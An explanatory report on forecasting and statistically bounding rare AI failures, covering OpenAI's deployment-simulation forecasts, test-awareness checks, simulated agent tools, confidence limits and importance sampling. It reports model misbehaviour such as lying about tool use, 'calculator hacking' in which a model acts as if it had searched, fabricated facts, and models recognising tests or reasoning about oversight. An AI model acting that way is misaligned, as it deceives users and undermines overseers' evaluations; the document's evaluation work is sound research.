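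The size of the rates is harder to predict than the direction. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

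A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are 100 times as common as others, and any method that roughly identifies the common ones will score well. The correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates, calculated from the rates that Williams and colleagues publish for GPT-5.4.

Five of the 20 categories show how much the forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied in quality. All rates are per 100,000 responses:

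| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best on lying about tools, where the simulation correctly predicted that the rate would triple. It did worst on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a large drop, but the rate more than tripled and ended up 21 times higher than the forecast. That forecast, 1.7 per 100,000, was based on only about three flagged responses from roughly 200,000 replayed GPT-5.2 conversations. But chance can't explain the error, because even nine flagged responses would have given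 a forecast of about 4.5 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would forecast failures better than the previous model's rates, and the results did not support it. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of failures observed later. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two thirds of the time.

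The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Excluding fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead, while excluding lying about tools would have put it further behind. A copying error also listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better until the researchers corrected it.

Williams and colleagues argue that the simulation is most useful when rates change. Measured by the ratio between predicted and actual rates, its forecasts were more accurate than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. The split partly guarantees this result, because the old rate is by definition within a factor of 1.5 of the new one in any category that changed by less than that. The simulation's success on large changes would be more useful if it could also identify them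 in advance, but for calculator hacking it predicted a large change in the wrong direction.

The comparison with Challenging Prompts was more favorable to the simulation, which gave better estimates in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). However, Williams and colleagues corrected a mistake in the baseline after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmation of their hypothesis. The team also made some of the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release. They registered a first set in March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

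Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but the comparison doesn't reveal errors the graders make in both sets of responses. The check after release therefore validates a forecast of how often the graders will flag responses, not of how often the model fails. To detect deceptive behaviour, the graders often need to read the model's reasoning, which future models may write less openly.

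### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. Williams and colleagues separated these by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from GPT-5.2, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it answers its own, and r(5.4) for its rate in real use. Then

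forecast / actual rate = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

Only the conversations differ in the first bracket, so it measures the input mismatch. Only the environment differs in the second, so it measures the environment mismatch. If the old conversations double a rate and the simulated environment halves it, the two mismatches cancel, and the forecast will be right by accident and may fail for the next model.

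The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was sampling software that differed from the version serving real users. They have since fixed this, and forecasts for later releases can show whether the fix was enough.

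The mix of conversations also changes while a model is in use. For the typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than between one model and the next, although the reverse was true for the categories with the most variation. OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during these deployments, so users' behaviour may not explain all of the variation. A failure rate for "GPT-5.2 in use" therefore needs dates as well as a model name, and the most recent conversations are probably the best ones to replay.

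Forecasts can only cover failures that somebody is tracking, so step 3 of the method matters as much as the rates. Williams and colleagues knew of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, calculator hacking. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and they found it when they later ran their search on a simulation of that release.

A search of GPT-5.4's responses found no new kind of misbehaviour, and the researchers concluded that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of responses. This conclusion assumes that the search never misses a behaviour that occurs ten or more times in the sample, and one known success is weak evidence for that. Users can provide another check after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can find unknown failures from the way users respond.

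### Whether the simulation looks like a test

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check whether replayed conversations look like tests. GPT-5.2 produced all the responses, and separate copies of it judged whether each conversation was a test, whether the model had said it was in an alignment test, and whether it had reasoned about how people were overseeing it.

| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Model said it was in an alignment test | Model reasoned about oversight |
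|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | Within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic |
| Traditional alignment tests | 98.9–100% | 1.2–26.8% | 62–76% |

Traditional tests of ability were as easy to identify as alignment tests, usually because of their format. An exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py" was often enough to identify one. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests were mostly from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

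Models sometimes wrongly suspect a test in real use, and a realistic simulation should reproduce those mistakes. If a model behaves unusually well when it makes this mistake, that behaviour affects its failure rate in deployment, so the model should suspect a test equally often in both settings. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests why models suspect a test slightly less often in simulation. Tool errors and other surprises make models suspect a test in real use, and a simulation without simulated tools may contain fewer of them.

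But equal averages don't prove that the model behaves the same way in each conversation. In the experiment, GPT-5.2 also continued its own old conversations, which avoided a difficulty in real forecasts, where a new model continues conversations that a different model began.

Li and colleagues came closest to an outside check on this point. They had six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google regenerate the ends of one another's conversations and then judge whether the results came from tests. Differences between the models that wrote the original conversations explained 8% to 11% of the variation in the judgments, even after the judging model had rewritten the last nine messages. Every judge rated conversations that began with a Claude model as more like real use.

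This result doesn't show that models detect the replay itself. The effect may be smaller between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which come from the same company, but it is a larger concern when testing one company's model on conversations from another company's model. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same model family.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model is an agent. An agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and by the time of the test those files and services have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the test is supposed to predict.

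Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to imitate the tools' replies. They tried this on roughly 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate and GPT-5.4 as the imitator. The imitator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from the time, and a database of past tool replies. It also had read-only access to some network services.

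To test realism, they showed another GPT-5.4-based judge one real run and one simulated run and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A simulation that fools this judge may still fail to predict failures. The imitator and the judge were based on the same model, so they may overlook the same details, and a more capable agent could notice details that GPT-5.4 misses. A more relevant check compares how often GPT-5.4 misbehaves in real and simulated tasks. OpenAI reports that the rates were "just about, within error bars" of each other. However, the tasks came only from runs for which OpenAI had the complete code, and its employees may use agents differently from its customers.

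### Checking without access to private traffic

All of this evidence comes from OpenAI researchers assessing their own company's models with graders built on OpenAI models. Registering the forecasts and publishing the failures makes the study more credible. However, no outside group appears to have replicated the forecasts, and nobody without OpenAI's private traffic could repeat the study exactly.

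Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. WildChat is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that volunteers shared in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Using WildChat, they also correctly identified which of two models misbehaved less in a given category 63.9% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

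Some errors are much larger than the average. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models and found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

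Outside testers usually can't read a commercial model's full reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid this reasoning from the graders, the average error for misaligned behaviour on WildChat rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found the error roughly tripled for one category, concealing uncertainty.

Public conversations allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the responses. The resulting ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment in invented scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether the two methods agree because both detect serious misalignment or because common faults, such as made-up facts, dominate both scores.

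They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the check can't rule out a bias that the company's models share. Using a judge from a different company would be a better test, and outsiders could run it because the prompts are public.

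## Turning test results into a bound

Suppose a tester has written the failure criterion, fixed the configuration, drawn prompts at random from real traffic, and made sure the system behaves as it does in use. The tester runs 1,000 trials, each with a different prompt, and counts three failures. The estimated failure rate is 0.3%, but another 1,000 trials could easily produce one failure or six. The tester therefore needs an interval, which is a range of true failure rates that fit the count reasonably well.

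### From a count to an interval

If the trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of exactly k failures in n trials is

P(k) = [n! / (k! · (n − k)!)] · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

This is the binomial distribution. The part in square brackets is the number of ways to choose which k trials fail. Suppose three of 1,000 trials fail. To find the upper end of a 95% interval for p, the tester raises p until the chance of three or fewer failures falls to 2.5%. To find the lower end, the tester lowers p until the chance of three or more failures falls to 2.5%. The resulting interval runs from 0.06% to 0.87%. Statisticians call this the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval.

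A safety claim usually needs only an upper limit, so the tester can put the whole 5% error probability on that side, which lowers the limit from 0.87% to 0.77%. The limits below are one-sided unless they belong to an interval.

The 95% describes how often the method works over many repetitions of the test. Suppose 1,000 testers each run 1,000 fresh trials on a system whose true failure rate is 0.4%. About 18 of them will see no failures and wrongly report that the rate is below 0.3%. The other 982 will report correct limits, above 0.4%. Whatever the true rate is, at most 5% of testers using the exact method will get a wrong limit in the long run.

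A tester who has calculated a limit of 0.3% can't tell whether they are one of the unlucky 18. They also can't say that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%. People commonly read confidence intervals this way, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, but that statement requires a Bayesian method, which assigns a probability to each possible rate before the test.

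### When nothing fails

If all n trials go well, the upper limit is the p at which a clean test would have a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. A claim of "below 0.1%" needs about 3,000 clean trials, and a claim of "below one in a million" needs about 3 million. For the reactor at Sizewell B, the original target of one failure in 10,000 demands would have required about 30,000 clean test demands, and the accepted claim of one in 1,000 would have required about 3,000.

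Each failure raises the number of trials that the same claim requires:

| Failures | Upper 95% limit | Trials needed for "below 0.1%" | Trials needed for "below one in a million" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17,000 | 17.0 million |

The smallest test is risky for the developer because a system that meets the claim can still fail it. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the claimed limit of 0.1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the developer instead plans for about 9,150 trials and allows up to four failures, passing supports the claim equally well, and the system's chance of passing rises to 52%.

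### Error bars for language-model tests

The usual advice for language models is simpler than the exact method. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating a standard error from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. For results that are either success or failure, the 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(estimate × (1 − estimate) / n)

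Miller also recommends publishing the number of questions alongside each score and, when two models answer the same questions, analysing the difference between their scores on each question. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the noise cancels out.

Bowyer and colleagues accept this formula for tests with thousands of questions but object to its use on small ones. When a test finds no failures, the estimate and its standard error are both zero, so the interval has zero width even though the system could still fail. They simulated tests with known true rates to see how common such problems are. With 100 questions per test, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often in smaller tests.

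Those simulations drew the true rate evenly between 0 and 1, so most of the simulated systems failed often. For rare failures, even 1,000 trials can be far too few. The imaginary chatbot from the beginning, with a failure rate of 0.05%, has no failures in 61% of tests with 1,000 prompts, and each of those tests gives an interval from 0 to 0. The formula's "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate only about 39% of the time. The formula's accuracy depends on the number of failures. In *Driving to Safety*, a report by the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) use the bell curve only when they expect more than 30 failures.

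Bowyer and colleagues instead recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation from 1927 that gives sensible results near zero. They consider the exact interval wider than necessary. That objection is fair when describing a model's score, but the exact method is safer for setting an upper limit on the rate of a dangerous failure. After 3,000 trials with no failures, Wilson's one-sided limit is 0.090% and the exact one is 0.0998%. A system with a true rate just above 0.090% has a 6.7% chance of completing all 3,000 trials without a failure, so for that system Wilson's limit would be too low more than 5% of the time.

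### Repeated responses to one prompt

All of these formulas require independent trials, and repeated responses to one prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts.

Survey statisticians measure the loss by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of responses per prompt, and ρ is the intra-prompt correlation, the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. ρ is 0 if every prompt has the same failure probability, in which case each response counts as an independent one, and 1 if every prompt either always fails or never fails, in which case repeats add no information. With 300 prompts, ten responses to each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 3,000 responses give as much information as 3,000 / 5.5, or about 545, independent ones.

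The imaginary chatbot has ρ = 0.5, because its variance comes almost equally from prompts and answers. It has a 22% chance of a clean test with 3,000 different prompts, but a 74% chance with 300 prompts asked ten times each. The chance would be 76% with 545 different prompts, the number the formula gives, so the formula approximates this test well.

After a clean test, however, the tester can't estimate ρ, because the results don't vary. The tester can safely count prompts instead of responses. If none of 300 random prompts failed in ten responses, then at most about 1% of prompts would fail at least once in ten. The average failure rate per response can't be higher than that share, so it is also at most about 1%, whatever ρ is. A tester who ignored the repetition would have claimed a bound of 0.1%.

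Related prompts cause the same problem as repeated ones. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that allowing for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, those questions give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. (Miller measured this factor of three on questions that share a passage, although the software library *evalci* (2026) attributes it to repeated responses to the same question.) On another reading test, RACE-H, grouping raised the standard error by only 10%, so testers have to measure the effect on their own data. Bowyer and colleagues add that in small tests even Miller's corrected intervals contain the true rate too rarely.

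Repeating prompts still helps when new ones are hard to write. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, answering every question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, because this changes the system's behaviour and can increase the differences between questions.

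### Failures that shallow tests miss

By the zero-failure formula, five clean responses to a prompt support only the claim that the prompt fails less than 45% of the time.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (September 2026), by Broadwater and a co-author, shows how much such a test can miss. They gave 5,694 requests from AIR-BENCH to two small open models and collected five responses to each request, then 150 more in a separate run.

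| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, 5 responses per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate, 150 responses per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 5 | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 150 | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts clean in the first run that failed in the second | 790 of 4,923 (16.0%) | 214 of 5,610 (3.8%) |

The short test measured the average failure rate on these prompts almost exactly but missed about half of the Qwen prompts that can fail and most of the Gemma ones. If every Qwen prompt had failed 7.5% of the time, about 32% would have failed at least once in the five-response run. Only 13.5% did, so the failures were concentrated on certain prompts.

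The researchers could partly predict which of the clean prompts, those that passed the short test, would later fail. They trained a model on the wording of the prompts and the results of the short test, then used it to rank the clean prompts by risk. For Qwen, 40.8% of the prompts in the riskiest tenth later failed, compared with 16.0% of all clean prompts. Picking the clean prompts most similar to ones that had already failed worked almost as well. Testers can use either method to decide what to test next, but the failure rate on prompts chosen for their risk does not estimate the overall rate.

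Some of these hidden failures are probably mistakes by the judge, a language model that agreed with a human reader on only 80% of 200 responses. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, independently each time, it would flag at least one of 150 responses for about 14% of prompts that produced only safe responses. But the actual judge flagged only 3.8% of the clean Gemma prompts, so false alarms can explain most of Qwen's 16.0% only if the judge made many more of them on Qwen's responses than on Gemma's.

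### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

When trials take a long time, it is impractical to show a very low failure rate with the 3/n bound. Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars, using as a benchmark the 2013 US rate for human drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles when the study was published. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. If the death rate were the same as for human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a similar claim about injuries would require only a few million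 miles without one.

Aircraft software has even stricter requirements. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a common limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this limit would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years, so the limit isn't excessive. But supporting a claim that software meets it would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure.

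Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years before its first failure, and the first failure among 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years. To reliably distinguish this system from one that fails ten times as often, testers would have to wait for about three failures, or 342 years with 10,000 copies.

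Butler and Finelli then examine two ways around this limit. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they cite, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause failures most often show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In their data from a command and control system, the expected time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.7 between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose by a factor of 11.7.

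The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing the same for a single program. A developer who multiplies a model's failure rate by a safety filter's miss rate also assumes independence.

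How much of this argument applies to chatbots depends on the cost of a trial. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing could work for a system that receives inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in a test. A developer can similarly speed up testing by running thousands of copies of a chatbot at once. At the price Broadwater reported for small open models, 3 million judged responses would cost about $250. Finding 3 million representative prompts and a judge that makes almost no false alarms would be much harder. For long agent tasks, cost alone rules out such tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's simulated network used 73.1 million tokens, so even 3,000 runs of that length would use about 220 billion. Methods that estimate the probability of rare failures from fewer samples can help, but they require further assumptions.

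### Sample size and sample space

The figures of 275 million miles and 1.14 million years concern only sample size, and they hold only if every mile or hour of testing is representative. Whether a completed test supports a claim about use depends on the sample space and the probabilities over it. When someone on a mailing list calculated that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, Thomas (2016) added in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the cars would have to drive those miles under the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

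In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody could yet predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. A tester can adjust the limit in one simple case, when the shares of known kinds of use change but the failure rate within each kind stays the same and no new kinds appear. The tester multiplies the limit by the largest factor by which any kind's share has grown. Suppose that 150 of 3,000 failure-free trials, or 5%, were medical questions, and that the medical share later grows to 15%. Even if medical questions caused every failure, tripling their share would at most triple the overall failure rate, so the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.3%.

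### Stopping early and retesting after a fix

A confidence limit describes what would happen if the tester repeated the whole procedure, so it depends on the rule for stopping the test. Suppose the first failure occurs on trial 3,000 and the tester stops there. The upper limit is 0.16% if the plan was to run 3,000 trials, but 0.10% if the plan was to run until the first failure. The limits differ because the two plans have different sets of possible results. Many Bayesian methods don't depend on the stopping rule in this way.

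Changing the plan after seeing the results can make the limit wrong too often. For example, suppose a tester claims "below 0.1%" after 3,000 clean trials, but if there is a single failure, extends the test to the 4,700 trials in the table above and makes the claim if nothing else fails. Each stopping point looks correct by itself, but together they give a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Stopping at the first failure and making no claim is harmless, because it gives a bad system no extra chance to pass.

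Discarding failed tests is much worse. If the tester runs the 3,000 trials up to ten times and reports only a run with no failures, a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes about 40% of the time. A valid limit would have to include every trial from every run.

A fix updates the system, so the earlier clean trials count only if there is evidence that the fix broke nothing. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to get that evidence except by running the program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. The simplest sound procedure is to restart the count at zero, so if the system fails on trial 2,900 and is then fixed, it needs another 3,000 clean trials.

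The retest also needs new prompts, because the old set is no longer a random sample for a system that the developer has trained on its failures.

Even with fresh prompts, repeated cycles of fixing and testing give a bad system many chances to pass. If ten successive fixes all leave the true failure rate at 0.1%, the chance that at least one of the ten versions passes a 3,000-trial test is again about 40%. To keep that chance at 5% over ten cycles, the developer would have to require about 5,300 trials without a failure from each version.

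## Estimating failures too rare to show up in testing

A tester who runs 10,000 trials and sees no failures can claim a failure rate below about 0.03%, by the zero-failure bound. Researchers have three ways to estimate lower rates without running more trials. They can choose trials that are more likely to fail and correct for that choice, extrapolate from prompts that come close to failing, or calculate the probability from signals inside the model. Each method relies on an assumption about the sample space in place of the additional trials.

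### Sampling where failures are likely

Importance sampling draws prompts from a distribution the tester chooses, Q, instead of the real input distribution, P. The average failure probability is Σ P(x) · p(x), where p(x) is the per-prompt failure probability. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

Σ P(x) · p(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x) / Q(x)] · p(x)

The right-hand side is an average over prompts drawn from Q, in which a failure on prompt x counts as P(x) / Q(x) failures instead of one. So the tester draws n prompts from Q and calculates

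estimate = (1/n) · Σ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] · fᵢ

where fᵢ is 1 if trial i fails and 0 if it doesn't. The division works only if Q(x) is above zero for every prompt that can both arrive and fail. This is the support condition. Q can safely ignore prompts on which the system never fails, if the tester knows which those are.

Suppose a travel company's chatbot gets half of its answers wrong when a booking includes 29 February, which happens in 1 in 10,000 prompts, and never fails otherwise. Its failure rate is 0.005%, and a test with 1,000 random prompts has a 95% chance of showing no failures. A tester who suspects the problem makes half of the 1,000 prompts leap-day bookings. Each of these gets a weight equal to the share of such bookings in real use divided by their share in the test, or 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of them fail, so the estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00005,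 or 0.005%. The standard error is about 5% of the estimate. Random sampling would need nearly 7 million prompts to be as precise.

Now suppose the chatbot also fails on every prompt in Georgian, and that these are another 1 in 10,000 prompts. The true failure rate is then 0.015%. If the tester's Q contains no Georgian, the estimate is still 0.005%, with the same small standard error and no sign that anything is missing.

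Meeting the support condition barely helps if Q gives the missing prompts too little probability. If Q includes Georgian once in a million prompts, a failure on a Georgian prompt has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.000001 = 100. In 999 tests out of 1,000, no Georgian prompt appears, and the estimate is 0.005%. In the remaining test, one appears, and the estimate jumps to about 10%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many tests is exactly right, but practically every individual estimate is wrong.

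A common precaution, called defensive sampling, is to draw some of the prompts from P itself. If a tenth of them come from P, no weight can exceed 10, which prevents wild overestimates but not underestimates. Only about 100 of 1,000 test prompts are then an ordinary random sample, so a kind of failure that never appears in testing could still occur in up to 3% of real use. Importance sampling can therefore measure a suspected failure very precisely, but it can give a weaker limit on unsuspected failures than plain random testing would.

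### Letting early failures choose the sample

Testers usually don't know in advance where the failures are. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses early failures to find them. The paper turns the names and numbers in nine school maths problems into blanks, which gives about 100,000 versions of each problem. P gives every version the same probability. The procedure, called the cross-entropy method, first samples from P and notes which values appear in the problems that the model gets wrong. It then shifts Q part of the way towards those values, samples again, and repeats this ten times.

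The method works because the failures were concentrated on a few values. On one problem, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came from versions where the number of cups of water was 1, because the model converted cups to teaspoons when it shouldn't have. On another, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b came from versions with the fraction 2/7. On a third, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came from versions with an area of 35, where the model got 35 × 43 wrong.

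The largest reduction in the number of problems needed for an equally narrow interval was 156-fold. It came from Gemini on the problem with the area of 35, when the model answered each version 16 times and the majority answer counted. With a majority of four answers, the reduction on the same problem was only 1.06- to 1.27-fold. Every other combination of model, problem and number of votes gave a reduction between about 1- and 17-fold.

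Voting makes such a difference because it changes what counts as a failure. If wrong answers agree and ties count as failures, a vote over 16 answers fails less than once in 10,000 times on a version of the question that the model gets wrong 10% of the time, but 97% of the time on one it gets wrong 70% of the time. Voting therefore removes scattered mistakes and leaves a few versions that nearly always fail, which are easy to find with Q. Someone who asks the question once can still get a scattered mistake, so the measured rate doesn't apply to them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may help less without voting. They also count each version as one inference, however many answers go into the vote.

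Most of the failure rates they measured were well above 0.001%, the rate implied by the "five nines" (99.999% correct answers) in the title. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of versions and Qwen on 0.0614%, a real difference between two models that both look perfect on an ordinary test. When a model made no mistakes, the researchers had nothing to fit Q to, so they used the exact upper bound on the failure rate for a million trials without a failure, 0.00053%. The cross-entropy method reduces the number of samples needed to measure a failure rate, but only if random sampling can already find some failures.

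Every weight requires P(x), which for the maths problems is 1 divided by the number of versions. In real traffic, nobody can say how likely a customer is to type one exact paragraph, so a tester has to work with kinds of prompt whose shares they can get from a usage log, as in the leap-day example.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

The weights are easier to calculate when the randomness comes from the model. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes, so anyone with access to the model's parameters can calculate exactly how likely it was to give a particular answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to estimate p(x) for one harmful request at a time.

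They first measured how much ordinary tests miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak and collected one answer to each request at temperature 0, then 10,000 at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
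| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns measure different quantities, and they differ in temperature as well as in the number of tries. The judge's false alarms also accumulate over 10,000 answers, so they may account for some of the second column.

Collecting 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues sampled from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then reweighted the results. A harmful answer that the copy is 10,000 times as likely as the original to give counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. They can satisfy the support condition by blending the copy with the original, so that any answer the original might give remains possible. They chose the copy's settings with a version of the cross-entropy method, because a copy too different from the original gives harmful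 answers that the original would hardly ever give, which makes the estimates erratic.

The method matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, it can estimate a failure probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary answers would contain no failures 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues got similar reductions for flattery and made-up facts on harmless prompts, and the reductions were larger for rarer behaviours.

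The comparison supports the method only for probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000. At that probability, brute force with 10,000 answers finds no harmful ones 37% of the time, and the researchers left out requests for which it had found none. Some of their estimates are far smaller, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which no sampling could confirm. If the original model can be harmful in a way that the modified copy rarely reproduces, the estimate will almost always be too low, as with the Georgian prompts.

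A tiny failure probability for one prompt may also be a poor guide to the risk from similar prompts, because it applies only to that exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each of 309 of the requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.3 in 10 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. If people used all 26 wordings equally often and the other 25 were as safe as the original, the average would be about 1.1%, roughly 80,000 times the original figure.

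So an efficient estimate of p(x) solves half of the problem. A tester could draw 300 prompts from real traffic and learn p(x) exactly for each one, but the sample might still miss kinds of prompt that make up less than 1% of traffic.

### Extrapolating the tail

Jones and colleagues try to predict how likely the worst prompts are to produce harmful answers in a deployment much larger than the test. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in a thousand tries and one that does so once in a million will both look safe in a small test. But a tester who knows these probabilities can see from the difference how quickly the chance of a harmful answer rises among rarer prompts.

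Let t(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. This is a quantile of the distribution of p(x). In a deployment of n prompts, the worst one will typically have a failure probability of around t(n). With 1,000 test prompts, the tester can measure t(100) and, less reliably, t(1,000). The method supplies t(100,000) in four steps:

1. Estimate p for every test prompt.
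2. Convert each p to a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of prompts with a score above s) = a · s + b.
4. Set the share to 1/n, which gives s = −(ln n + b) / a, and convert the score back to a probability, t(n) = exp(−exp(−s)).

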